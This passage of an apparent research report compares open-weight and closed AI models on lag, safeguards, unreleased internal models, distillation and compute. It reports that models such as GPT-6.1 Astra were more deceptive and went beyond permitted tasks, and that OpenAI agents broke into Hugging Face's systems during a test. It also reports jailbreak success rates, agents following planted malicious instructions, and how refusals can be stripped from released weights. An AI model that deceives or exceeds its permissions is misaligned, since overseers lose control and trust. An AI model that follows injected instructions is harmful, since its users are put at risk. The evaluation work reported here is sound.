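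CAISI's position gives some reason to suspect bias. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its remit refers to "adversary" systems. When CAISI published the 2025 results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." CAISI is also the US government's main point of contact for the American companies whose products it tests.

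The results show less bias than the announcement. CAISI reported that K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 in mathematics and found that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American rival on most tests. It also rated GLM-5.3 higher on ExploitBench than Z.ai did, though the best-of-three rule helped raise that score. In separate tests, Britain's AISI also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. AISI isn't a neutral check, because Britain is an ally of the United States, but the two institutes used largely different tasks.

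### Refusals and lost safeguards

CAISI's 2025 assessment found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with, which puts their own users at risk.

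GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI found that it refused most of 30 openly malicious cybersecurity requests and that none of the publicly known attempts to hijack an agent worked on it. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones. V4 Pro refused only occasionally in AISI's tests. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the joint test's tasks, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks.

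Z.ai's extra two weeks of safety work do not seem to have made GLM-5.3 hard to misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the comparison with Claude needs to be repeated independently.

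Many of the protections around a closed model are outside the model itself. The developer can monitor requests, block dangerous ones with separate programs, ban users, fix weaknesses as they emerge and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights, because people can run private copies that nobody else can see. The released weights still include the model's trained tendency to refuse, but AISI says anyone who has them can often remove it easily. Refusal rates are therefore some guide to how an open-weight model will respond to an ordinary user, but little guide to what a determined attacker could get from it.

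When the institutes compared GLM-5.2 and K3 with American models on cybersecurity, they switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The public uses those models with the safeguards on, so for someone intent on misuse, the practical advantage of a closed model over a downloadable one may be smaller than the scores suggest.

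## Accounting for models that have not been released

The lags in the previous sections start on the day a closed model became publicly available. By then, its developer had usually been using it for weeks or months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the public frontier when Moonshot published its weights, but probably more than three months behind the models closed laboratories were already using.

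### From training to general release

A closed model normally goes through four stages. The developer finishes training it, lets its own staff use it, gives access to selected outsiders and makes it available to everyone. Some models skip a stage or never reach the last one.

The stages can overlap, which makes the end of training hard to date. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an internal model that had been in training since August 28. On September 1, OpenAI set it to work on famous unsolved problems in mathematics, and partway through switched to a further-trained version. Training may also have started before August 28. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted a large reinforcement-learning run that day after a pause. If that was the same run, some of the training took place before the pause. The start of internal use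 is therefore usually a better date to count from.

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely inside the company on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems, according to the model's system card (the safety document that accompanies a launch). On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would give the model to a small number of partners for defensive security work. It held back a general release because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Zvi recalls in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, a much earlier language model, as a general precaution.

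The table below gives the known dates for six models. "By" marks the latest possible date.

| Model | End of training | Internal use | Restricted access | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about August 2022 (pre-training only) | unknown | unknown | March 14, 2023 |
| o3 | unknown | by December 20, 2024 | unknown | April 16, 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | unknown | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | none announced |
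| GPT-6 Astra | unknown | by August 1, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | after September 3, 2026 (day unknown) |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | unknown | by September 28, 2026 | unknown | shelved September 28, 2026 |
| OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model | still in training on September 8, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | unknown | none by November 29, 2026 |

Most of the 2026 dates come from the developers' own documents. The release dates for GPT-4 and o3, and o3's announcement date, come from Epoch AI's list of models. The date for GPT-4's training comes from Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, which puts the end of pre-training about seven months before release. GPT-4 needed further training after that, so OpenAI had the finished model for only part of those seven months.

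OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits its results to an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, and Willison (2026) linked to that post on August 1, so the model existed by then. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations. The last row relies on Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which in late November still described the mathematics model as not public. How that model relates to GPT-6.2 Astra is unclear.

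### What the delay adds to the lag

If closed developers held every model back for the same number of days, every public lag would be too short by that number. Time that an open-weight developer spends holding its own model has the opposite effect:

lag between laboratories = public lag + closed developer's holding time − open-weight developer's holding time

Holding time here runs from first internal use to public release.

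On METR's measure of long tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking was 204 days behind o3. OpenAI had announced o3 in December, 117 days before releasing it in April, so the lag is 321 days if counted from the announcement. This assumes that the December version was already as good at these tasks as the April one. If OpenAI improved it in between, the lag is between 204 and 321 days. The time Moonshot held its own model before release would also have to be subtracted, but nobody outside the company knows how long that was.

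K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag is counted from September 1, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, to the release of K3.1 Pro's weights. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Fable 5.1 but had been running an early version internally since August 1 at the latest. If that version could already have matched K3.1 Pro's score of 337 on the Progress Index, the lag was at least 95 days. If not, the lag depends on when Anthropic began using Fable 5.1 internally, which is unknown. Assuming Anthropic did so 42 days before release, the gap between Mythos Preview's internal use and its restricted release, the lag was 106 days.

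Longer delays in releasing closed models can also make open-weight models seem to be catching up. Raschka measured a lag of 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro, an apparent improvement of a month. But OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks that summer. If it had released Astra on August 1, and Astra had scored at least 337, K3.1 Pro's lag would also have been at least 95 days. The shorter lag may therefore be due more to OpenAI's caution than to Moonshot's progress.

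A model that is never released leaves little trace in the public record. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled an October launch because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the model was also better than earlier OpenAI models at completing demanding work without help. OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days after the cancellation.

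### Open-weight developers also hold models back

Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights, which reduces the 95-day estimate to 83. It had done the same with Kimi K3 in July. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work. Developers may also delay releasing weights partly because no other host can undercut them until the weights are out.

These are only the visible delays. Moonshot must also have tested K3.1 Pro before October 23. If it spent 31 days doing so, the lag between the two laboratories falls to 52 days, less than the public lag. A large correction for one laboratory's unreleased models can therefore be nearly canceled by the correction for the other's.

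Which figure to use depends on the purpose. Someone who needs a downloadable model should use the date the weights came out. Customers willing to use Moonshot's own service had K3.1 Pro 52 days after Fable 5.1. The correction for holding times matters mainly for comparing the laboratories' research or judging what the closed companies can already do.

### Why developers wait and why they hurry

Safety work explains the best-documented delays. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had this ability, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking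 a security test.

Such measures can slow internal use as well as release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new safety tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it, followed by a period of restricted use inside the company. OpenAI also paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new rules until it complied. A safety delay therefore doesn't give the developer a full extra month of advantage for every month the public waits.

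Cost is another reason to delay a model's release. OpenAI checks every Astra request that involves tools for signs of unauthorised behaviour, and says this takes significant computing power. A new model may also need far more computation than customers would pay for. The system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, used about 130 billion output tokens. At GPT-6.2 Astra's public price of $40 per million, that would cost $5.2 million.

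Competition can lengthen or shorten the delay before a model's release. A company that keeps a new method secret gives rivals less to imitate, and Redwood Research says that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. But Redwood Research also argues that competition now pushes companies to release models fairly soon after training and evaluation. A month's delay is a large loss when a flagship is replaced after only 75 days, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was.

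Competition can also speed up an announcement without speeding up the model's release. OpenAI started its mathematics effort on September 1 after hearing rumours that somebody else had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. It had a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem on September 5 and published it three days later. In October, it was still working on releasing the model and gave no date, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

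### How far ahead internal models are

Published estimates of how far internal models lead public ones disagree, and few give a number. Redwood Research doubts that employees of AI companies now learn about new capabilities much sooner than outsiders. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that internal systems are considerably ahead of public ones, citing an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad while still months from release. People in online discussions sometimes assume a six-month lead without data to support it.

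The dates in the table support an intermediate estimate for 2026, and one to three months is a reasonable guess for how long developers have recent flagships before outsiders do. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for six weeks before partners got it, and OpenAI had Astra for at least 33 days before its first outside customers did. The mathematics model had been in internal use for 89 days by November 29. The ten months for o1 suggest that the lead can be much longer when a developer has a new method and little pressure to sell it. Adding those ten months would increase DeepSeek-R1's lag behind o1-preview from 130 days to about 14 months, but only if the earliest version of o1 was already as good as the one OpenAI released.

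The gap is easier to estimate in time than in ability. OpenAI calls the mathematics model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, but the seemingly huge jump in results is hard to interpret because the two models had very different resources. By August 1, Astra had solved ten long-standing problems but none of the Millennium Prize Problems, and five weeks later the new model solved one, Navier–Stokes. The tokens for Astra's ten results would have cost no more than about $2,000 per problem at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*, said the company had not spent much on each problem and could go much further. In the Navier–Stokes effort, the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once.

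Later results make it harder to attribute the jump to spending alone. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The average result took computation equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, drawn from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, so the model probably failed on most of them. It looks stronger than Astra at research mathematics, but the published material isn't enough to estimate its lead in months.

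### What outsiders cannot observe

Developers choose which results to publish. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that OpenAI should also publish the problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae. Several mathematicians suspected the model had picked some of the questions itself, which would make its success rate hard to compare with anyone else's. OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked whether it had.

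Outsiders can check a proof without access to the model, but this reveals little about the model's general ability and doesn't show whether it would be better than Astra at programming or office work. About 42% of the main results in the October collection came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Experts found a serious error in three of the manuscripts, and OpenAI withdrew them. For a later result on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, OpenAI asked five outside physicists to check that the Lean version matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they accepted it on November 10, but that OpenAI had not shared the 1,147-page written proof.

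Some mathematicians object to laboratories testing advanced problems on models that researchers cannot use. The advisory group OpenAI consulted about publishing the manuscripts has asked laboratories to stop, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

Even a developer with access to its internal model may struggle to say how far ahead it is. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on many of its most objective tests, so the company relied partly on trends and its staff's impressions. Outsiders also depend on developers to disclose that such models exist. If a closed laboratory had a model as good as K3.1 Pro before August 1 and never said so, even the 95-day estimate is too short.

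## Training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs

A closed developer can hide its model's weights, but it has to show customers some of the model's output, and other developers can train on that output. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Companies also distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. How much the student learns depends largely on whether its developer can see the teacher's probabilities, its reasoning or only its final answers.

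### Matching the teacher's probabilities

At each step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training text shows only which token came next, while the stronger model's probabilities also show which other tokens would have fitted and how well.

The difficulty is that a good teacher is usually so confident that the other words get almost no probability. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, solved this with a temperature, T, that evens out the probabilities:

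q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of option i and q_i is its probability. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's normal probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the milk into the", and the teacher gives scores to just three words:

| Word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 6 | 88% | 55% |
| bowl | 4 | 12% | 33% |
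| shoe | 0 | 0.2% | 12% |

At T = 1, "shoe" has almost no effect on training. At T = 4, the student gets a clear signal about all three words. During training, the student's own probabilities use the same temperature, and the procedure minimises

loss = −T² × Σ_i p_i × log(q_i)

where p_i is the teacher's probability and q_i the student's. The factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. After training, the student goes back to T = 1.

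Hinton and his co-authors tested the method on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at T = 20, it made 74. Only the large network was trained on slightly shifted copies of the images, so the small one must have learned some tolerance for shifted digits from the probabilities alone.

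They then removed every 3 from the images used to train the student. After they adjusted one number that had made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. They chose the adjustment using the test set, which inflates the result. Even so, the student had apparently learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

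This method needs the teacher's probabilities for every option. Closed services generally return only text, so in practice the developer needs the teacher's weights. The method suits a company shrinking its own model, or anyone with an open-weight teacher.

### Training on written answers

Training on text is simpler. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers and trains the student to predict them token by token.

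In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the models did no better than they had before this training, and sometimes worse.

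The imitation models learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the weaker model also used one 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% after. The share of its answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers who didn't know the subject could easily mistake a confident answer for a correct one.

On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before training and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. The same model reached 27 when trained instead on 6,000 generated questions in the style of the test. The researchers had modelled those questions on ten examples from the test's validation set, so the result applies to cases where a developer knows roughly what users will ask.

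Gudibande and colleagues concluded that building a better base model helps far more than collecting more imitation data. But their base models were weak by later standards, and their imitation data was about a thousandth the size of the pre-training text. The imitation data also consisted mainly of short answers, without the reasoning steps behind them.

### Training on reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the text a reasoning model writes before its answer. A student model trained on traces learns from the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

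In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with R1 and used them to train six open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, without reinforcement learning. The table compares these models with a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, and with two closed models that did not reason at length. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

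| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Llama | 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled Llama | 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
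| Qwen, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | unpublished | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | unpublished | 16.0% | 65.0% | 38.9% |

The smallest student beat both closed models at competition mathematics but scored about half as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on science questions and less than half as well on programming. Some of its lead in mathematics came from its starting model. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), which followed DeepSeek's choice of starting models, lists the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter ones as Qwen's mathematics versions.

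The comparison with reinforcement learning is more informative because both 32-billion-parameter models belong to the same family. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, one model scored 26 points lower on AIME than the distilled one. DeepSeek also reports that its early attempts at reinforcement learning on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve their scores on that test. A developer with a good teacher model can therefore give a small model skills that it would struggle to acquire through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek tested only its own training recipe, and a better one might narrow the difference.

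Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* that far fewer traces can be enough. They collected 59,000 questions and generated traces for them with Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model. They discarded questions that a 7- or 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could already solve, and picked 1,000 of the rest across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces. Training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen on them took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre processors, or about seven processor-hours.

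The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before training and 15 afterwards. It solved 17 when the researchers also kept it reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The Gemini teacher solved 18. Training on 1,000 randomly picked questions worked much worse than training on the selected 1,000, and training on all 59,000 worked hardly any better.

A grading model judged only 53.6% of the answers in the 1,000 examples to be correct, so the student can't have gained mainly by memorising solutions. More likely, it had already learned much of the mathematics in pre-training and learned from the examples to use it at length, checking and correcting its steps. Muennighoff and colleagues also stressed that their model's score rose steadily as it reasoned for longer. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) weakened that part of their claim by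 finding the same pattern in models with and without distillation, and tracing it mostly to the low scores that result when researchers cut the reasoning short. The jump from 8 problems to 15 doesn't depend on that pattern.

Scores improved less on science questions than on mathematics in both experiments. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student closed about 86% of the gap between the standard Qwen model of the same size and R1 on AIME mathematics problems, but only 58% on GPQA Diamond science questions. This may be because student models learn problem-solving methods more easily than specialist knowledge.

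### Scoring the student's own attempts

A student that trains only on the teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer itself, and the teacher's probabilities serve as marks for each token:

mark = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a word a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the mark is −2.3, and training makes that word less likely in that position. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher 60%, the mark is +1.1, and the word becomes more likely. The average mark over many of the student's answers is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. Training pushes that difference towards zero.

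The teacher can run on a separate server and be much larger than the student, according to *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of training software. But both must normally use the same tokenizer, because the teacher has to score the exact tokens the student produced. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) works on lifting this restriction. Developers usually apply the method late in training, but *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) moves it to between pre-training and fine-tuning, and compares the student's 16 most likely tokens at each step.

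Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, note that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use on-policy distillation and report large gains. Their own experiments with small models show that it can also fail. In one, DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model learned little from the higher-scoring 7-billion-parameter model in the same family, because both had learned from the same material. It improved much more when its teacher was a version of the larger model with extra reinforcement learning in mathematics.

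In another experiment, Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled it from a 7-billion-parameter model that scored slightly higher. The student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning and ended up at about the same level as when its own earlier, weaker version was the teacher. The researchers conclude that the student copies the teacher's pattern of reasoning, whether or not that pattern is better than its own. When the patterns differ too much, it helps to train the student on the teacher's written answers before distillation.

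On-policy distillation can also be done using only the teacher's text. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained a second model to tell the student's answers from those of GPT-5-Chat, a closed OpenAI model. The student earned a reward when its answers looked like GPT-5-Chat's, and the second model kept training so that the student could not exploit its weaknesses. The table shows how GPT-4o scored a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student. The right-hand column covers prompts from a different collection than the training prompts.

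| Training | Familiar kind of prompt | Different collection (Dolly) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 49.1 |
| Teacher's written answers | 50.6 | 48.2 |
| Rewards for resembling the teacher | 52.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5-Chat (the teacher) | 51.7 | 49.8 |

The student's scores slightly exceed GPT-5-Chat's, but this doesn't show that the two models are equally capable. The student was only 1.7 points behind before any distillation, so the test barely separates them. The test also measures how good a chat answer looks to another model, and the 2023 experiment showed how easily students learn to produce answers that look good. The comparison between training methods is more useful. Training the student to copy written answers lowered its score on the unfamiliar prompts, while rewarding its own attempts raised it.

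### What a closed service lets outsiders copy

| Method | What the developer needs | Possible through a closed service? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | The teacher's weights, or all its probabilities | No |
| Written answers | Text | Yes |
| Reasoning traces | The full reasoning as text | Only if the service shows it |
| Marks for the student's attempts | The teacher's probabilities for the student's text, and usually a shared tokenizer | No |
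| Rewards for resembling the teacher | Text | Yes |

"Yes" means that training on a model's outputs is technically possible, whether or not the service's terms allow it. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes training smaller open models on frontier models' reasoning traces as routine. But closed developers have made this harder. According to *TraceForge* (2026), the strongest models now return only an answer or a short summary of their reasoning.

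Hiding a stronger model's reasoning is only a partial barrier to training a weaker model on its outputs. *TraceForge* reports that a 9-billion-parameter student did well on two coding tests after training on reasoning that another model had reconstructed from the context and final answers. Those tests consist of short, public exercises of a kind that some base models can recite from memory, so the result is weak evidence of how the student would perform on long programming jobs.

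A service also blocks some abilities completely. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* mentions a US official's accusation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude Fable's outputs, and suggests that this could explain K3's weakness at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would include few responses to them. The leading American models, tested without such filters, averaged 76% on ExploitBench, compared with 32% for K3.

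No experiment has tested this explanation. K3 could also have done badly because Moonshot gave it less hacking practice, or because writing an attack takes many steps that depend on one another. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks nearly as often as Claude Mythos in Anthropic's test, so open-weight developers can reach this ability despite the filters.

### When the student is too small

A stronger teacher can produce a weaker student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this systematically with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of text. They measured each model's loss, its error in predicting new text. In simplified form, their result is:

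student's loss = teacher's loss + h × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

N is the student's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the experiments. The second term measures how imperfectly the student copies the teacher, and it shrinks with a larger student or more data. The factor h grows as the teacher gets better, because a better teacher's probabilities are harder for the student to reproduce. Beyond some point, improving the teacher raises the second term by more than it lowers the teacher's loss, and the student gets worse.

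Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beat ordinary training with limited computation, but ordinary training always caught up given enough. Larger students needed more computation to reach that point. Distillation also made sense only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, since training a teacher just to make one student took more computation than it saved. A developer who buys a closed model's answers meets this condition because someone else has already trained the teacher. But the study used the teacher's full output probabilities in pre-training, so its figures may not carry over to fine-tuning on the teacher's text.

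A student with 1.5 billion parameters learned a good deal of mathematics from DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion. This doesn't contradict the scaling study's findings, because DeepSeek was teaching a narrow skill, while the study measured how well the student predicted text in general. The quality of the starting model matters as well as its size, since DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama student did no better on AIME than a Qwen student less than half as large.

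### What a matching score can hide

A student can match its teacher's benchmark score and still behave differently. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) argues that developers should report these differences along with the score. The position paper gathers experimental evidence, including a study of distilled code models in which students could keep their accuracy on ordinary tests, but their performance under deliberate attack dropped by up to 285% more than their teachers' did.

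Wang also lists calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A student may learn to reproduce a teacher's answers without learning how uncertain the teacher was about each one. A buyer who relies on a model to flag uncertain cases would notice this loss, but a benchmark that only counts correct answers would not show it.

Student models also copy their teachers' faults. Busbridge and colleagues warn that a teacher's biases reach the student even when the distillation text is unbiased. Good behavior can also pass to the student. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models produced less toxic output as they added ChatGPT data. Wrong answers in the training data did little harm in s1, where the student was learning how to work through problems, but they would matter more in data meant to teach facts.

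### Which abilities transfer

| Ability | How well it transfers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Style and format | Very well, even from short answers | Experiment: Gudibande and colleagues |
| Step-by-step mathematics | Well, from reasoning traces | Experiment: *DeepSeek-R1*, Muennighoff and colleagues |
| Coding | Well on short problems, less reliably when inputs change | Experiment: *DeepSeek-R1*, and the code study that Wang cites |
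| Behaviour on unfamiliar tasks | Poorly from written answers, better from feedback on the student's attempts | Experiment, on chat prompts only: Chi and colleagues |
| Factual recall | Poorly, unless the training questions resemble the test | Experiment, on 2023 models: Gudibande and colleagues |
| Tool use | Unclear | Mostly opinion: Wang |
| Long autonomous work | Probably poorly | Inference from Li and colleagues |

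The evidence is weakest for the abilities that matter most to agents. Wang recommends checking whether a student still chooses its tools sensibly and recovers from failed attempts, but gives no measurements of how much students lose these abilities. Open-weight models can clearly use tools well, since GLM-5.2 came within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 on a command-line test. But their developers also train them with reinforcement learning, so the test can't show how much distillation contributed.

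The main evidence about long autonomous work is that the teacher's scores become less reliable later in the student's answer. Li and colleagues saw training become unstable at the later tokens first, and they doubt that the method will work for long reasoning or for agents in its current form. Their experiments used mathematics problems with answers of up to about 32,000 tokens. An agent's task can run to millions of tokens, and much of that text is files and command results that neither model wrote. A student could still learn parts of such work, such as how to read an error message or when to run a test, from shorter examples.

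## Why open-weight models trail, and why not by more

Distillation lets a developer copy abilities that another company paid to create. It is only one reason why open-weight models are months rather than years behind, and how much it contributes is disputed. Open-weight developers have roughly a tenth of the computing power of the leading closed companies, as well as less expert data and fewer paying customers. They make up much of the difference because repeating a result takes fewer resources than finding it.

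### What a tenth of the compute should cost

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese open-weight developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, not the final training run, so a developer with less money can test fewer ideas and also has to train smaller models. Some methods also bring larger gains at larger scale, which favours developers with more compute.

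How many months a tenfold shortage should cost depends on how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by what current methods get out of each unit. If it grows tenfold a year for everybody, a developer with a tenth as much is one year behind. If it grows fourfold a year, the developer is 20 months behind:

lag in years = log(compute gap) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

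These growth rates are assumptions, but most lags measured in 2026 were four to eight months, well below either answer. To be only six months behind, the poorer developer would need to get about three times as much out of each unit of compute as the closed companies in the first case, and five times as much in the second.

### Testing the compute explanation on individual models

Epoch AI's May 2026 table lists training compute for some of the models on its index, but the figures for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 are speculative.

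| Model | Kind | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | closed | March 2023 | 21 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | closed | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, July version | open-weight | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open-weight | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | closed | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open-weight | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
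| Kimi K2.5 | open-weight | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 used a sixteenth of the compute of GPT-5, came out almost four months later and scored 3.5 points lower. It scores within a point of Grok 4, which used about 120 times as much compute, but that comparison makes compute seem less important than it is. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored higher with about an eighth of the compute, and Epoch AI thinks that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size.

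The comparison with Grok 4 also doesn't account for V3.2 coming out nearly five months later, after methods had improved. Over longer periods, methods improve much more. GPT-4 used five times as much compute as V3.2 but scores 20 points lower.

The compute figures cover training the model but not the experiments that preceded it. If V3.2 learned from a closed model's outputs, its abilities also depend partly on compute that another company used. The scores are uncertain too, with Epoch AI's confidence intervals running from 143 to 152 for V3.2 and from 144 to 154 for Grok 4. The index also relies partly on public tests, which tend to overstate the abilities of open-weight models.

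Data and methods can matter a lot even when compute is equal. Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out 11 days apart and used almost the same amount of compute. Qwen3 scored 5 points higher, which is about four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The uncertainty interval for gpt-oss's score is wide, so the true difference may be smaller, but OpenAI's greater resources didn't guarantee a better model of that size.

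### Chips and export controls

The strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, and American export controls restrict the sale of the most advanced chips to China. This leaves them short of chips when a model becomes popular. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers 48 hours after it launched Kimi K3 because requests were close to the limit of its machines. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, thinks China lets its companies publish such strong models partly because they have too few chips to serve customers, according to comments quoted by thezvi.

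Chinese developers seem to get some advanced chips despite the export controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said in July 2026 that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Another official said in February that DeepSeek trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chip. If the officials are right, the controls have made chips scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers without cutting off their access.

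Nobody has isolated the effect of the controls on the lag. American open-weight models provide a rough comparison, because their developers can buy any chip they can afford. Amazon's Ergo was almost three times as far behind the frontier at release as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Cloutier and colleagues write that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ended the momentum that DeepSeek-R1 had given open models, although Meta had plenty of chips. Access to chips is therefore not enough to keep up, even if a lack of them slows a developer down.

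### Expert data, customers and staff

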